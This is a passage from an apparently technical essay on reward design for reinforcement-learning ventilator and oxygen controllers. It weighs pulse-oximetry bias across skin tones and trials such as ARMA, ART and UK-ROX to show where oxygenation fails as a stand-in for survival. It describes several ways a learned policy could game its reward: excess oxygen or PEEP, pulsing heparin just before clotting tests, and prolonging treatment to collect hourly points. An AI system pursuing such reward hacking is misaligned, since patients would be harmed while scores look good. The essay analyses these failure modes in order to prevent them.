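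Saturation falls quickly when arterial oxygen pressure drops below 60 mmHg, so it is a good alarm for low oxygen. This is the best physiological argument for including it in a reward, but saturation is a poor guide to oxygen pressure above 80 mmHg. If a pulse oximeter reads 98% and may be wrong by two points either way, the patient's oxygen pressure could be anywhere from 82 mmHg to several hundred. In a patient on far too much oxygen, the pressure can fall from 300 to 100 mmHg while saturation falls by only two points. An upper limit on the rewarded range discourages some of this excess, but its size still cannot be determined from the reading.

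The curve also shows that two targets in Ward and colleagues' reward conflict. Besides saturation, the reward scores arterial oxygen pressure in the same way, with a target of 75–95 mmHg in their printed example, for a 30-year-old woman. On the standard curve, a saturation of 90% corresponds to about 59 mmHg. This is 16 mmHg below the target, so the pressure term is −3.5, which outweighs the +0.5 for saturation. At 97%, the pressure is about 90 mmHg and earns +0.5. The full reward is therefore higher at 97% than at 90%, although the saturation term alone is higher at 90%. The two targets overlap only at a saturation of about 95%. Ward and colleagues' own version of the ARDSnet protocol, a set of rules for ventilating patients with ARDS, pairs 88–95% with 55–80 mmHg, which fits the curve well.

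### A failing lung behind a steady reading

A reward for oxygen saturation can stay constant while a patient's lungs fail if the fraction of inspired oxygen (FiO2) keeps rising. In a hypothetical example, a patient's lungs get steadily worse over 12 hours, and the policy raises FiO2 just enough to keep saturation constant. The ratio of PaO2 to FiO2, which clinicians use to judge how well the lungs take up oxygen, falls over the same period.

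| Hour | FiO2 | PaO2 (mmHg) | Saturation | PaO2/FiO2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 80 | 96% | 250 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 80 | 96% | 178 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 80 | 96% | 133 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 80 | 96% | 100 |

By the usual definition of ARDS, a ratio of 250 is mild and a ratio of 100 is severe. The patient has gone from mild to severe, but *medDreamer*'s reward for saturation is +a in every row. IntelliLung's three oxygen terms are also at their maximum throughout.

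The two rewards that penalize strong settings do fall. Lee and colleagues' reward drops by 0.75 when FiO2 reaches 0.60, and Ward and colleagues' drops gradually. But these deductions depend on the setting, not on the condition of the lungs. A patient with healthy lungs who received 80% oxygen unnecessarily would incur the same deduction as this patient, who needs it.

Lee and colleagues include the PaO2/FiO2 ratio among the policy's inputs. The policy can therefore treat the patient differently at hour 12 than at hour 0, but the reward favors this only if the difference affects later saturation or penalties, because it contains no survival term. The rewards in *medDreamer* and IntelliLung count survival or ventilator-free days, so a deterioration like this one may eventually lower their returns, though many other things will have happened to the patient by then.

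The pneumonia alone could have caused the decline, in which case raising FiO2 was good care. But the ventilator could also have caused it by delivering breaths that were too large. The intermediate rewards are the same in both cases, so a policy that injures the lungs and then raises FiO2 to keep saturation up can score as well, hour by hour, as one that gives the best available care for a worsening disease.

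### Ways to raise the reading

Increasing FiO2 is the quickest way to raise saturation, but high concentrations of oxygen are toxic and can make parts of the lung collapse. Nitrogen normally helps hold the air sacs open because blood absorbs little of it, whereas the oxygen that replaces it can pass into the blood. PEEP can reopen collapsed sacs, but the pressure may overstretch those that were already open. Larger breaths can also raise saturation, but Lee and colleagues cite evidence that they cause inflammation and fluid in the lungs. Yet they penalize breaths only from 10 millilitres per kilogram, so a policy can go well beyond the protective limit of about 6 without penalty.

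Some methods of raising saturation can even reduce the oxygen that reaches the rest of the body. Apart from a little that dissolves in the blood, the supply is approximately

$$\text{oxygen supply (mL/min)} \approx 1.34 \times \text{haemoglobin (g/L)} \times \frac{S}{100} \times \text{blood flow (L/min)}$$

Suppose a patient has 100 grams of haemoglobin per litre, close to the median among Martin and colleagues' patients, and a blood flow of 5 litres a minute. At 90% saturation, the oxygen supply is about 603 mL a minute. If higher PEEP raises saturation to 96% but reduces blood flow to 4 litres a minute, the supply falls by 15%, to about 515 mL a minute. The three range-based rewards would treat the change in saturation differently, and *medDreamer* would score it as a clear improvement. The blood-pressure term in *medDreamer*'s reward might offset this, but blood pressure is only a rough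 guide to blood flow.

Lee and colleagues trained some policies without the two penalties on strong settings and tested them on simulated patients, whose next state was an average of what had happened to similar patients in the records. One of these policies, a small decision tree, finished every episode with saturation at 95% or above, but it used an aggressive FiO2 (55% or more, given how the study grouped the settings) in 99.25% of steps. A policy that imitated clinicians finished 98.1% of episodes in the same saturation range and used an aggressive FiO2 in only 25.57% of steps.

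About 87% of the patients started with saturation above 95%, where the saturation term is zero whatever happens next. Without a penalty, the reward did little to discourage giving them extra oxygen. With the penalties, the share of steps with an aggressive FiO2 fell to 12% or less. Some of the penalized trees never chose high oxygen, and among their patients who finished below 95%, saturation fell by one to two points on average. A designer cannot simply forbid strong settings, because very ill patients sometimes need them.

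The simulation is good evidence that a saturation reward permits heavy use of oxygen, but it cannot establish the last condition for gaming, that patients do no better or do worse. It has no measure of lung injury, and its predictions of saturation were off by about 1.6 points on average at each step.

A longer planning horizon does not necessarily help if the reward omits lung injury. Ward and colleagues' controller plans over only about two hours, whereas lung injury can take days to appear. Their reward compensates by scoring plateau pressure directly. It subtracts four points for each cmH2O above 30, the same penalty as for a saturation 16 percentage points outside the range. It is the only one of the four formulas that includes a measure of the pressure actually reaching the lungs.

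### When the clip is wrong

So far we have mostly assumed that the pulse oximeter measures saturation correctly. The device shines red and infrared light through the finger and estimates saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. Skin pigment, cold fingers, nail polish and poor circulation can distort the estimate.

In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They defined hidden hypoxaemia as an arterial saturation below 88% despite an oximeter reading of 92–96%. According to the teaching case *The Silent Saboteur*, they found it in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. That whole range of readings lies within IntelliLung's safe range for SpO2, and readings of 94–96% also earn full credit in *medDreamer*. Under either reward, a policy can therefore score well while the patient's arterial saturation is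 dangerously low.

*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern among US veterans in general hospital wards. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024) concluded that hidden hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that too few comparable studies exist to say how far this leads to unequal harm.

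Most of these studies relied on recorded race, a crude measure of skin tone. Martin and colleagues measured skin tone with an optical instrument and compared 11,018 oximeter readings with simultaneous arterial samples. At the same true saturation, the five devices read 0.6–1.5 percentage points higher on average in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin. Even this small difference had a large effect on missed hypoxaemia. When arterial saturation was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 7.6–62.2% of measurements for dark skin and 1.2–26.9% for light skin, depending on the device.

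A small average error can have this effect because clinicians and reward formulas use thresholds. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91% and a clip's random error has a standard deviation of two points. A clip with no bias will read above 94% about 7% of the time. If the clip reads 1.5 points too high on average, that rises to about 23%.

Martin and colleagues tested cheap fingertip devices that the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic, so their figures don't apply directly to intensive-care monitors. They cite a pilot study in which a critical-care oximeter considerably overestimated oxygen saturation in patients with darker skin, but the study had only 12 patients.

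The error also varies between devices. In Leeb and colleagues' laboratory tests on 34 healthy volunteers, nine of 11 oximeters performed worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. Hughes, Chen and colleagues published a larger laboratory comparison in April 2026 and found a more positive bias on darker fingers in 11 of 34 devices, according to ICCN (2026), a newsletter by the respiratory therapist Javier Amador-Castaneda. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled nine studies of a single device and found almost no difference, with a gap of 0.28 points at the lowest saturations. A hospital can reduce the problem by choosing its oximeters carefully, but a developer working from old records usually cannot tell which device produced a reading.

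### What regulators have proposed

Martin and colleagues point out that the current international standard requires tests on only ten people and has no requirement about skin tone. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed stricter testing in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (FDA, 2025), a draft that would replace its 2013 guidance. Manufacturers would test each device on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones and show that its bias does not vary too much with skin tone. The FDA also offered to review new labels within 30 days for existing devices that already meet the criteria. ICCN reports that both the American and international requirements were still under revision in 2026.

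Martin and colleagues doubt that the draft is strict enough. It would accept a difference in bias of 1.5 percentage points across a wide span of skin tones. That is about the largest difference they found, and they saw many more missed cases of hypoxaemia at that level. The size of the test group also matters. Hughes and colleagues found that 18 of their 34 devices could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the analysis included.

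In July 2026, Pennic's *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* reported the clearance of a clip with a stated accuracy of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse* announces a processor designed with the same aim. The claims in both are the manufacturers' own. The 1.6% is a root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random error, and Martin and colleagues found that this measure hardly reflected differences between skin tones even when the rates of missed hypoxaemia differed greatly. Better clips also won't correct the readings already in the databases that developers use for training.

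### What a policy inherits

A model that predicts deaths from SpO2 has the sensor's error in its input. Martins, Matos and colleagues measured the effect of this error by training two otherwise identical models, one on SpO2 and one on arterial saturation. According to ICCN's summary, among patients whose oximeter read at least three points too high, the SpO2 model identified 59% of deaths and the arterial saturation model identified 63%. The difference is modest and comes from a single retrospective dataset.

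In reinforcement learning, the error can enter through both the patient's state and the reward. Suppose two patients have a true saturation of 92%, but one's oximeter reads 92% and the other's reads 95%. *medDreamer* gives the first a reward of −a/2 and the second a reward of +a. During training, the second patient's settings look successful, even though the two patients' true saturation is the same. Training on more records from the same oximeters would only reinforce this mistake.

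IntelliLung has some protection because its reward gives arterial saturation and pressure together twice the weight of the pulse oximeter reading. But it reuses the last blood result until the next sample, so this protection depends on how recent the sample is.

A reward for changes in saturation, such as Lee and colleagues', would cancel an error only if it were the same in both readings, and oximeter error varies with saturation. All five of Martin and colleagues' devices read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so they tended to understate rises and falls. In sleep medicine, Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that scoring based on oxygen identified roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in White ones, although airflow measurements had defined the events in both groups.

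Old records also contain decisions that clinicians based on these readings. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, studied MIMIC-IV and eICU, two databases that supplied training data for IntelliLung. They estimated how Black patients' treatment would have differed if their oxygen measurements had followed the pattern seen in comparable White patients. The effect on whether patients went on a ventilator was less than half a percentage point in both databases. The effect on duration was larger, an extra 2.3 hours on the ventilator for Black patients in eICU and 7.4 hours in MIMIC-IV.

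These estimates depend on causal assumptions that the records cannot confirm. Zhang and colleagues also grouped true arterial saturation with the oximeter's error, so the extra hours are not due to the error alone. But if part of the effect is real, a policy trained on these records will learn from care that the error has already influenced.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Yousuf and colleagues include skin tone among their policy's inputs, so the policies have no direct way to learn to correct for the error. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (2023) cites an older finding that a target of 92% reliably indicated adequate oxygen in White patients, while Black patients needed a target of 95%. A single target range therefore gives Black patients a smaller margin of safety. Separate ranges by race would be a poor remedy, because race predicts skin tone only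 loosely and the error depends on the device. ICCN rejects any such correction and recommends better instruments, and a blood sample when the reading doesn't match the patient's condition.

The sensor's error could also lead to gaming if training favored settings that made the clip read too high. High PEEP could conceivably do this, because it can reduce blood flow to the fingers, and Martin and colleagues note that poor flow worsens the error related to skin tone. A policy could then be rewarded for high PEEP partly because the reading had become less accurate. This is speculation, but a developer could check for it by comparing SpO2 with arterial samples at each level of PEEP in the records.

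## What trials show about oxygenation and survival

A designer who rewards a policy for improving oxygenation assumes that better oxygenation helps patients survive. Even perfect oximeter readings would not show whether this is true. Old records cannot settle the question either, because the sickest patients have the worst readings and also receive different treatment. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so a difference in deaths too large for chance must come from the treatment. Several large trials have tested the assumption by comparing ways of ventilating patients or giving them oxygen. In most, clinicians followed a written strategy by hand, and in a few a machine followed fixed rules. None of them tested a learned policy.

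### When a surrogate carries the effect

Trial designers face much the same problem as reward designers. Deaths take time to count, so a trial may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of an outcome that patients feel or that decides whether they live. A correlation with survival does not make a surrogate valid. It must also carry the treatment's effect on survival. The statistician Ross Prentice put this condition formally in 1989:

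$$P(\text{death}\mid S, Z) = P(\text{death}\mid S)$$

Here Z is the treatment a patient received and S is the surrogate. Once a doctor knows S, learning Z should not change the estimated risk of death. The condition fails if the treatment also affects survival by some other route. In the simplest case,

$$\text{change in risk of death} = b\,\Delta S + d$$

where ΔS is the change that the treatment makes in the surrogate, b is the effect of each unit of that change on the risk, and d is everything the treatment does by other routes.

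Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that higher PEEP raises a patient's PaO2/FiO2 ratio by 30, and that each rise of 10 lowers the risk of death by one percentage point, for a total reduction of three points. If the same pressure also stretches the lungs and lowers blood pressure, and these effects raise the risk by five points, the patient's overall risk of death rises by two points even though the ratio has improved.

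It is also easy to overestimate b. Patients with low ratios may die more often because their disease is worse, and raising the ratio does not cure the disease. The correlation is also weaker than one might expect. *Prognostic factors in the acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Chen and Ware, 2015) cites several studies in which the ratio at the onset of ARDS did not independently predict death. This may be because the ratio depends so much on tidal volume and PEEP. In a study of 452 patients, the ratio separated high-risk from low-risk patients much better when doctors measured it after 24 hours, with PEEP of at least 10 cmH2O and FiO2 of at least 50%.

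Chen and Ware also cite evidence that patients whose ratio improves early under conventional treatment tend to do better. That improvement may simply mean that the disease is receding, so a patient whose ratio improves because someone raised PEEP will not necessarily do better.

A proxy reward has to meet a stricter standard than a surrogate in a trial. The surrogate only has to account for the effect of the treatments the trial compares, but a policy may choose among thousands of combinations of settings, each with its own d. Training on S alone favors the combination that raises S most, regardless of its d.

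### Smaller breaths and fewer deaths

The best evidence that ventilator settings affect survival comes from the ARMA trial, reported in *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000). It enrolled 861 patients with ARDS or a milder form of the same lung injury. Clinicians started one group at a tidal volume of 12 millilitres per kilogram, with plateau pressures limited to 50 cmH2O, and the other at 6 millilitres per kilogram, with a limit of 30 cmH2O. Over the first three days, plateau pressures averaged 33 and 25 cmH2O, respectively.

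Of the patients on larger breaths, 39.8% died before they could go home breathing unaided, compared with 31.0% of those on smaller breaths. The investigators stopped the trial early because of this difference, which amounts to about one death avoided for every 11 patients given smaller breaths (confidence interval about 7 to 40). Patients on smaller breaths also averaged 12 ventilator-free days, compared with 10 for those on larger breaths.

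Intensive-care doctors often cite ARMA as a trial in which the group with more deaths at first had better oxygenation. Washington University's *Critical Review Form*, a teaching appraisal of the trial, supports this indirectly. The two groups began with similar PaO2/FiO2 ratios (138 with smaller breaths and 134 with larger ones), and the appraisal lists a higher FiO2 among the drawbacks of smaller breaths. If patients needed more oxygen, their lungs were probably taking it up less well, though FiO2 alone does not determine the ratio.

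A reward can therefore lead to the wrong choice here even if it penalizes large breaths. Lee and colleagues' formula deducts twice as much for an FiO2 of 60% or more as for large breaths. If a patient's saturation would hold steady either on breaths of 12 millilitres per kilogram with 55% oxygen or on breaths of 6 with 60% oxygen, the formula gives the larger breaths a higher score.

Visible lung damage would also have been an unreliable guide. Air leaked from the lungs into the chest or nearby tissue in 10% of patients on smaller breaths and 11% of those on larger ones, so a reward that penalized such leaks would hardly have distinguished the two groups.

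Washington University notes that trials stopped early for benefit may overstate that benefit. It adds that breaths of 12 millilitres per kilogram were larger than many clinicians used at the time, which could also have exaggerated the effect. The clinicians knew which treatment each patient was getting. Still, Chen and Ware wrote in 2015 that smaller breaths were the only treatment definitively proven to reduce deaths in ARDS.

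### Better oxygenation and more deaths

ART, a trial in 120 intensive care units in nine countries, tested a way of opening collapsed parts of the lung. Two smaller, earlier randomized trials had suggested that similar methods improved oxygenation, made the lungs more flexible and reduced inflammation, without increasing air leaks. Systematic reviews had also suggested fewer deaths, though their evidence came mostly from trials with a high risk of bias.

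In *Effect of Lung Recruitment and Titrated Positive End-Expiratory Pressure (PEEP)* (Cavalcanti, Suzumura and colleagues, 2017), doctors first performed a recruitment manoeuvre, a few minutes of very high pressure meant to force collapsed air sacs open. They raised PEEP to 25, then 35, then 45 cmH2O, with another 15 cmH2O on top during each breath. Next they lowered PEEP from 23 to 11 cmH2O in steps of 3 cmH2O and measured the lungs' compliance (the volume they accept for each unit of pressure) at every step. They took the PEEP with the best compliance, added 2 cmH2O, and repeated the manoeuvre. After three patients needed resuscitation from cardiac arrest, the investigators reduced the highest PEEP to 35 cmH2O for the second half of the trial.

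The comparison group received lower PEEP and no routine manoeuvre. Both groups received small breaths, and their average plateau pressures stayed below 30 cmH2O. The recruitment group had a higher average PaO2/FiO2 ratio. The table gives the main results for the 1,010 patients analysed.

| Result | Recruitment and titrated PEEP | Low PEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 28 days | 55.3% | 49.3% |
| Deaths within 6 months | 65.3% | 59.9% |
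| Average ventilator-free days | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Air leaks within 7 days | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| Low blood pressure or more drugs to support it, first hour | 34.8% | 28.3% |
| All deaths within 7 days | 31.9% | 25.5% |
| Deaths within 7 days with uncontrollably low oxygen | 9.0% | 10.0% |

The last two rows, which are the most informative about oxygenation, show 30 more deaths in the recruitment group in the first week, but slightly fewer deaths with uncontrollably low oxygen. A lack of oxygen in the blood therefore probably did not cause the additional deaths. Cavalcanti and colleagues suggest overstretched lungs and impaired circulation as causes. In the formula above, d was large enough to outweigh any benefit from the better ratio.

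The doctors in ART chose PEEP for its effect on compliance rather than oxygenation, so the trial is not a direct test of maximizing the PaO2/FiO2 ratio. But compliance is also a proxy, and stepping through PEEP levels to find the one with the best compliance is a small optimization done by hand. Compliance rose only a little, and patients did no better. This comes close to meeting the four conditions for proxy gaming, with doctors in place of the training algorithm.

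The trial also showed that the recorded tidal volume, which ventilation policies commonly use, can be wrong. Continuous lung imaging of one patient in the recruitment group showed that, in more than 40% of breaths, air from one breath was still in the lungs when the next arrived. The patient effectively received 12 millilitres per kilogram while the ventilator displayed 6. If a policy were trained on such a patient's records, the outcome would be counted as a result of protective ventilation. Cavalcanti and colleagues think this overlap of breaths probably happened about equally often in both groups, but did more damage at higher PEEP.

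The increase in deaths is statistically fragile. Its P value was 0.041, and the threshold for significance was 0.042 because the investigators had already looked at the data twice. The Bottom Line's *ART*, an appraisal on a site that reviews intensive-care trials, gives the result a fragility index of 0, the number of patients whose outcome would have to change for the result to lose significance. The index can be 0 because the published analysis takes account of when patients died, while a plain comparison of the two death rates gives a P value of about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for that comparison runs from 0.2 percentage points fewer deaths to 12.1 more.

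The Bottom Line also doubts that the result applies everywhere, because most of the hospitals were in South America and death rates were high in both groups. The treatment also included extra fluids and muscle relaxants, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of pressure. Even if the increase in deaths was not real, the trial still counts against using oxygenation as a surrogate for survival, because the ratio improved and the same confidence interval nearly rules out an improvement in survival.

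### Trials of oxygen targets

ARMA and ART changed pressures and volumes, which in turn changed oxygenation. Other trials have changed the oxygen target itself. The largest to report so far is UK-ROX, published as *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025), which randomized 16,500 ventilated adults in 97 British intensive care units. Staff gave one group the least oxygen that would keep SpO2 at 90% (acceptable range 88–92%). Clinicians gave the other group as much oxygen as they saw fit. Staff adjusted the oxygen by hand in both groups.

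By 90 days, 35.4% of patients with the low target had died, compared with 34.9% of those with usual care. After adjustment for differences between the groups, mortality was an estimated 0.7 percentage points higher with the low target, with a confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher. Based on this trial, a large average benefit from the low target is very unlikely. Time in intensive care and days free of organ support were also similar in the two groups.

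The two groups' oxygenation differed less than their targets suggest. Among the roughly 15% of patients whose readings staff recorded hourly, saturation averaged 93.3% with the low target and 95.1% with usual care, although patients with the low target received 29% less supplemental oxygen. One reason is that saturation often stays above 92% on ordinary air, when staff have no supplemental oxygen left to reduce. Patients in the low-target group spent an average of about 40 hours in that state. British clinicians had also begun giving less oxygen in usual care. UK-ROX therefore compared saturations of roughly 93% and 95%, and it provides little evidence about 88% or 99%.

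A gap of that size can still make a large difference to a reward. *medDreamer*'s formula deducts points for a steady saturation of 93.3% and gives full credit for 95.1%, while IntelliLung's gives full credit for both. UK-ROX found no difference in deaths that would justify *medDreamer*'s distinction or a preference for the lower end of IntelliLung's range. Both groups spent only two or three hours below 88% on average, so the trial does not suggest that severe hypoxaemia is safe, and a penalty for very low saturation remains reasonable.

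Other trials in adults had mostly similar results. Healio's *Lower oxygenation target for acute hypoxemic respiratory failure does not reduce mortality* (2021) reports that a lower target did not reduce deaths at 90 days in HOT-ICU, a trial in patients with acute lung failure. OXY-BREATHES, a meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, pooled eight randomized trials with 19,658 ventilated patients. The risk of death at 90 days with lower targets was 1.03 times the risk with higher ones (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

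Two trials cited by Martin, Gould and colleagues are exceptions. In one, patients with covid-19 and severe hypoxaemia had more days alive without life support when treated to a lower oxygen target. In the other, ventilated children given less oxygen did better on a combined measure of organ support and death.

Nguyen and colleagues found a possible survival benefit from lower targets after cardiac arrest, but a later trial, LOGICAL, did not confirm it. LOGICAL randomized 1,840 unconscious adults in 53 intensive care units. According to ReachMD's *New Findings on Conservative Oxygen After Cardiac Arrest* (2026), both groups had a lower saturation limit of 90%. In the low-oxygen group, an alarm sounded above 95%, and staff could lower FiO2 to the level of room air. The other group had no upper limit and always received at least 30% oxygen. MRINZ's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen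 Therapy After Cardiac Arrest*, a statement from the institute that led the trial, reports that 38.2% of the low-oxygen group survived with good function at six months, compared with 39.7% of the other group. Paul Young, one of the trial's leaders, concludes that doctors need not avoid mildly high oxygen but should still avoid low or extremely high levels.

LOGICAL is part of Mega-ROX, a larger programme that compares lower and higher oxygen targets in ventilated adults. MRINZ reports that Mega-ROX has reached 40,000 participants in 137 intensive care units across 14 countries. As of December 2026, its main result, on deaths in hospital, has not been published.

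### Different targets for different patients

An average effect of zero can hide benefit to some patients and harm to others. Suppose a lower oxygen target reduces the risk of death by three percentage points in a third of patients and raises it by 1.5 points in the rest. A trial of any size would find no overall difference, yet choosing the right target for each patient would save lives. Mega-ROX's registration with ANZCTR, the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, describes it as a distinct possibility that some diagnoses call for less oxygen and others for more. The investigators have therefore built separate trials for particular diagnoses into the main one.

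Martin, Gould and colleagues cite a machine-learning analysis of earlier trial data that is consistent with this. Brain injury was more common among patients predicted to benefit from lower targets, and sepsis was more common among those predicted to benefit from higher ones. The UK-ROX results for sepsis also tended to favour higher targets, but the trial found no statistically significant differences between its subgroups. Nguyen and colleagues found that patients with sepsis spent more days without blood-pressure drugs when their targets were lower, which fits this pattern less well. The apparent benefit after cardiac arrest was also a subgroup finding until LOGICAL tested it.

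This is a good reason to learn oxygen targets from data rather than reward a fixed range of saturation, which sets the target before training begins. A program rewarded for keeping saturation at 94–98% has an incentive to keep every patient there, including those who would do better at 91%. A reward based on survival could in principle lead a program to set different targets for different patients, but the differences would be hard to find in old records, given that a randomized trial of 16,500 people has not established them.

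### Machines that hold the target

Better control of the same measurements does not necessarily help patients either. The ACTiVE trial compared IntelliVent-ASV, the rule-based commercial system, which has no learned policy, with ventilation by staff who followed a strict protocol. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results for 1,201 adults in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units.

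According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, the machine uses published formulas to find the combination of tidal volume and breathing rate that delivers the air a patient needs with the least effort. It also adjusts PEEP and FiO2 to keep SpO2 in range. The usual range was 92–96%, with presets of 88–94% for ARDS and 95–99% for brain injury, but doctors could override them. The higher range for brain injury is the opposite of what the machine-learning analysis of oxygen targets would suggest, so it is still unsettled how targets should be set for individual patients.

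The automatic system did better than staff on ventilation quality, a score that sorts ventilation into predefined zones. Of the patients on the system, 26.9% were in the worst zone, compared with 45.0% of those whose ventilation was managed by staff. But only 13% of patients, about 156 people, had enough data for this comparison, and they may not represent the rest. The Bottom Line also calls the criteria for the zones subjective.

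Patients did not clearly benefit from the machine. The median number of ventilator-free days was 16.7 with the machine and 16.3 with staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 28 days, 37.2% of patients had died with the machine and 36.5% with staff. Survivors spent slightly longer on the ventilator with the machine, 3.3 days compared with 2.6, although this could also be due to chance. Severe hypoxaemia and emergency measures such as turning patients face down were less common with the machine, but these differences were no longer significant after the investigators adjusted for the number of comparisons.

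The result has reasonable explanations other than a worthless quality score. The staff in the comparison group were experts who checked several times a day whether patients could breathe with less help, so there was less room for improvement than in most hospitals. Many patients were on a ventilator because of cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, and better ventilation may affect their survival less than it affects the survival of patients with failing lungs. The trial was also too small to detect modest differences in deaths. As The Bottom Line suggests, a machine that only matches expert staff could still be useful where such staff are scarce. However, the better score does not prove that the machine benefits patients.

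The same gap appears with simpler devices that control only oxygen. According to an appraisal on Critical Care Reviews, SAVE-O2 AI, published in August 2026, compared an automatic oxygen device with manual adjustment in 300 adults who were breathing for themselves on low-flow oxygen. Despite the trial's name, the appraisal describes the device as a closed-loop controller that responds to trends, and does not mention a policy learned by reinforcement. Patients on the device spent 85% of the time at a saturation of 90–96%, compared with 63% under manual control.

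Respiratory failure occurred in 14 of 152 patients with the device and 11 of 148 without it, and four patients with the device and five without it died. These numbers are far too small to show benefit or harm. Most of the improvement in time on target came from fewer readings above 96%, which fell from 29.1% of the time to 9.2%, while time below 88% fell only from 3.6% to 2.0%. In ventilated adults, trials that reduced exposure to oxygen have generally not improved survival, so there is little reason to expect most of this gain to save lives. Kelley's *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (2026), the announcement by the university that led the trial, stresses more precise control and fewer manual adjustments, which are real advantages for busy staff.

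Neonatal units have also tried automatic oxygen control, because both too little and too much oxygen can injure preterm infants. In short crossover trials, where each infant spends time under both automatic and manual control, oxygen saturation has generally stayed in the target range longer under automatic control. These trials cannot show whether automatic control helps more infants survive or keep their sight, because every infant receives both treatments within a few hours or days.

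As an unusual safeguard, each patient in SAVE-O2 AI wore two oximeters. The device used one to control the oxygen, and the other was the hospital's own, usually on the opposite hand. Automatic control increased time on target by 28 percentage points according to the device's sensor, but by only 14 points according to the hospital's. One likely reason is that the controller responds to its sensor's errors as if they were changes in the patient. If the sensor starts reading two points too low, the controller supplies more oxygen until the reading is back on target, which raises the patient's true saturation above the target. In one sleeping patient, a poor signal led the device to raise the flow to 15 litres a minute, and the patient then had a nosebleed. A learned policy rewarded using a single oximeter could look better than it is for the same reason. A second sensor that isn't used to calculate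 the reward would help reveal the problem.

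## Gaming the timing of measurements and the length of treatment

A second oximeter can reveal an error in the first, but it can't show what happens between measurements. If a reward counts only the patient's condition at the moments of measurement, a policy can score well by getting the patient into good condition just for those moments. A policy can also exploit a reward that adds or deducts points every hour by making treatment longer or shorter than the patient needs.

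### A pulse before each blood test

Staff check heparin's effect by measuring how many seconds a blood sample takes to clot. Patients may form clots if they get too little heparin and bleed if they get too much. Challen and colleagues suggested that their hypothetical heparin pump might learn to give a pulse of the drug immediately before each test.

Some invented but realistic numbers show how well this could work. Suppose the patient's clotting time is 30 seconds without heparin, the target range is 60–80 seconds, and staff test every six hours. Heparin has a half-life of about an hour in the blood, so assume that the extra clotting time also halves every hour. If each pulse raises the clotting time to 80 seconds, then t hours later it is

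$$\text{clotting time} = 30 + 50\times 2^{-t}$$

A sample taken ten minutes after the pulse shows an on-target clotting time of about 75 seconds. The clotting time drops below 60 seconds 44 minutes after the pulse, and below 40 seconds after about two hours and 20 minutes. By the next pulse it is 31 seconds, the same as without heparin. Every test is on target, but the patient is in range for only 44 minutes in every six hours, or 12% of the time.

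A steady infusion that holds the clotting time at 70 seconds would get the same reward as the pulses and keep the patient in range all day, but it would use more than three times as much heparin. If the designer added a small penalty for the amount of drug, which sounds like a safety measure, the pulses would get a higher reward than the steady infusion.

Testing more often helps only gradually if the pump can predict the tests. If it gave a pulse before every test, the patient would be in range 37% of the time with tests every two hours and 74% with hourly tests. Challen and colleagues list the demand for inconveniently frequent and expensive clotting tests as a separate hazard of such a pump. Testing at random times would be more effective. A pump that gave a pulse every six hours would then have a 12% chance of an on-target reading, which is also the share of time the patient would actually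 be in range.

The pump can learn this strategy only if it can try out pulses and predict when a test is due. A policy trained on hospital records is less likely to learn it, because staff normally adjust heparin after a test result rather than right before the next test.

### Old results in hospital records

Gaps between tests cause a related problem in hospital records, even when nobody times treatment to the tests. An hourly reward needs a value for every hour, so developers usually carry each test result forward until the next. In the heparin example, the completed record would show the patient in range 24 hours a day.

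Yousuf and colleagues filled gaps in IntelliLung's hourly data by carrying the last measurement forward. Four of the seven measurements in its range reward come from arterial blood and together account for two-thirds of the weight. Suppose a sample at noon is normal, the patient deteriorates at one o'clock, and the next sample is at six. The reward still includes the full two-thirds of a point for each hour in between and drops only at six. Training then links the drop to the settings at five o'clock, although the settings at noon may have caused it.

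This is mainly a problem of crediting the wrong decision. IntelliLung's policy would have difficulty timing its settings to blood samples, because it does not order the tests and its listed inputs do not include the age of each result. Without that age, it also cannot distinguish a fresh result from one that is several hours old.

The reward-design study *medR* handles old results more carefully. It multiplies the score for each measurement by a freshness weight:

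$$U = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Here Δt is the age of the result in hours, and τ sets how quickly the result loses weight. In the sample ventilation reward in *medR*, τ is 6 hours for SpO2, 8 for carbon dioxide and 12 for acidity. An eight-hour-old carbon dioxide result therefore has 37% of the weight of a fresh one.

### Paying for every stable hour

Many clinical rewards give points for each step in which the patient's readings are in range. *medDreamer*'s ventilation reward does this for saturation and blood pressure. A policy trained on such a reward can score higher by keeping a patient on treatment longer.

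Suppose a policy earns one point for every stable hour and a final reward of B when the patient leaves intensive care alive. The patient is ready to leave now. Leaving earns B, while waiting an hour earns one point plus the discounted final reward, γB. Waiting pays if

$$1+\gamma B > B, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad B<\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

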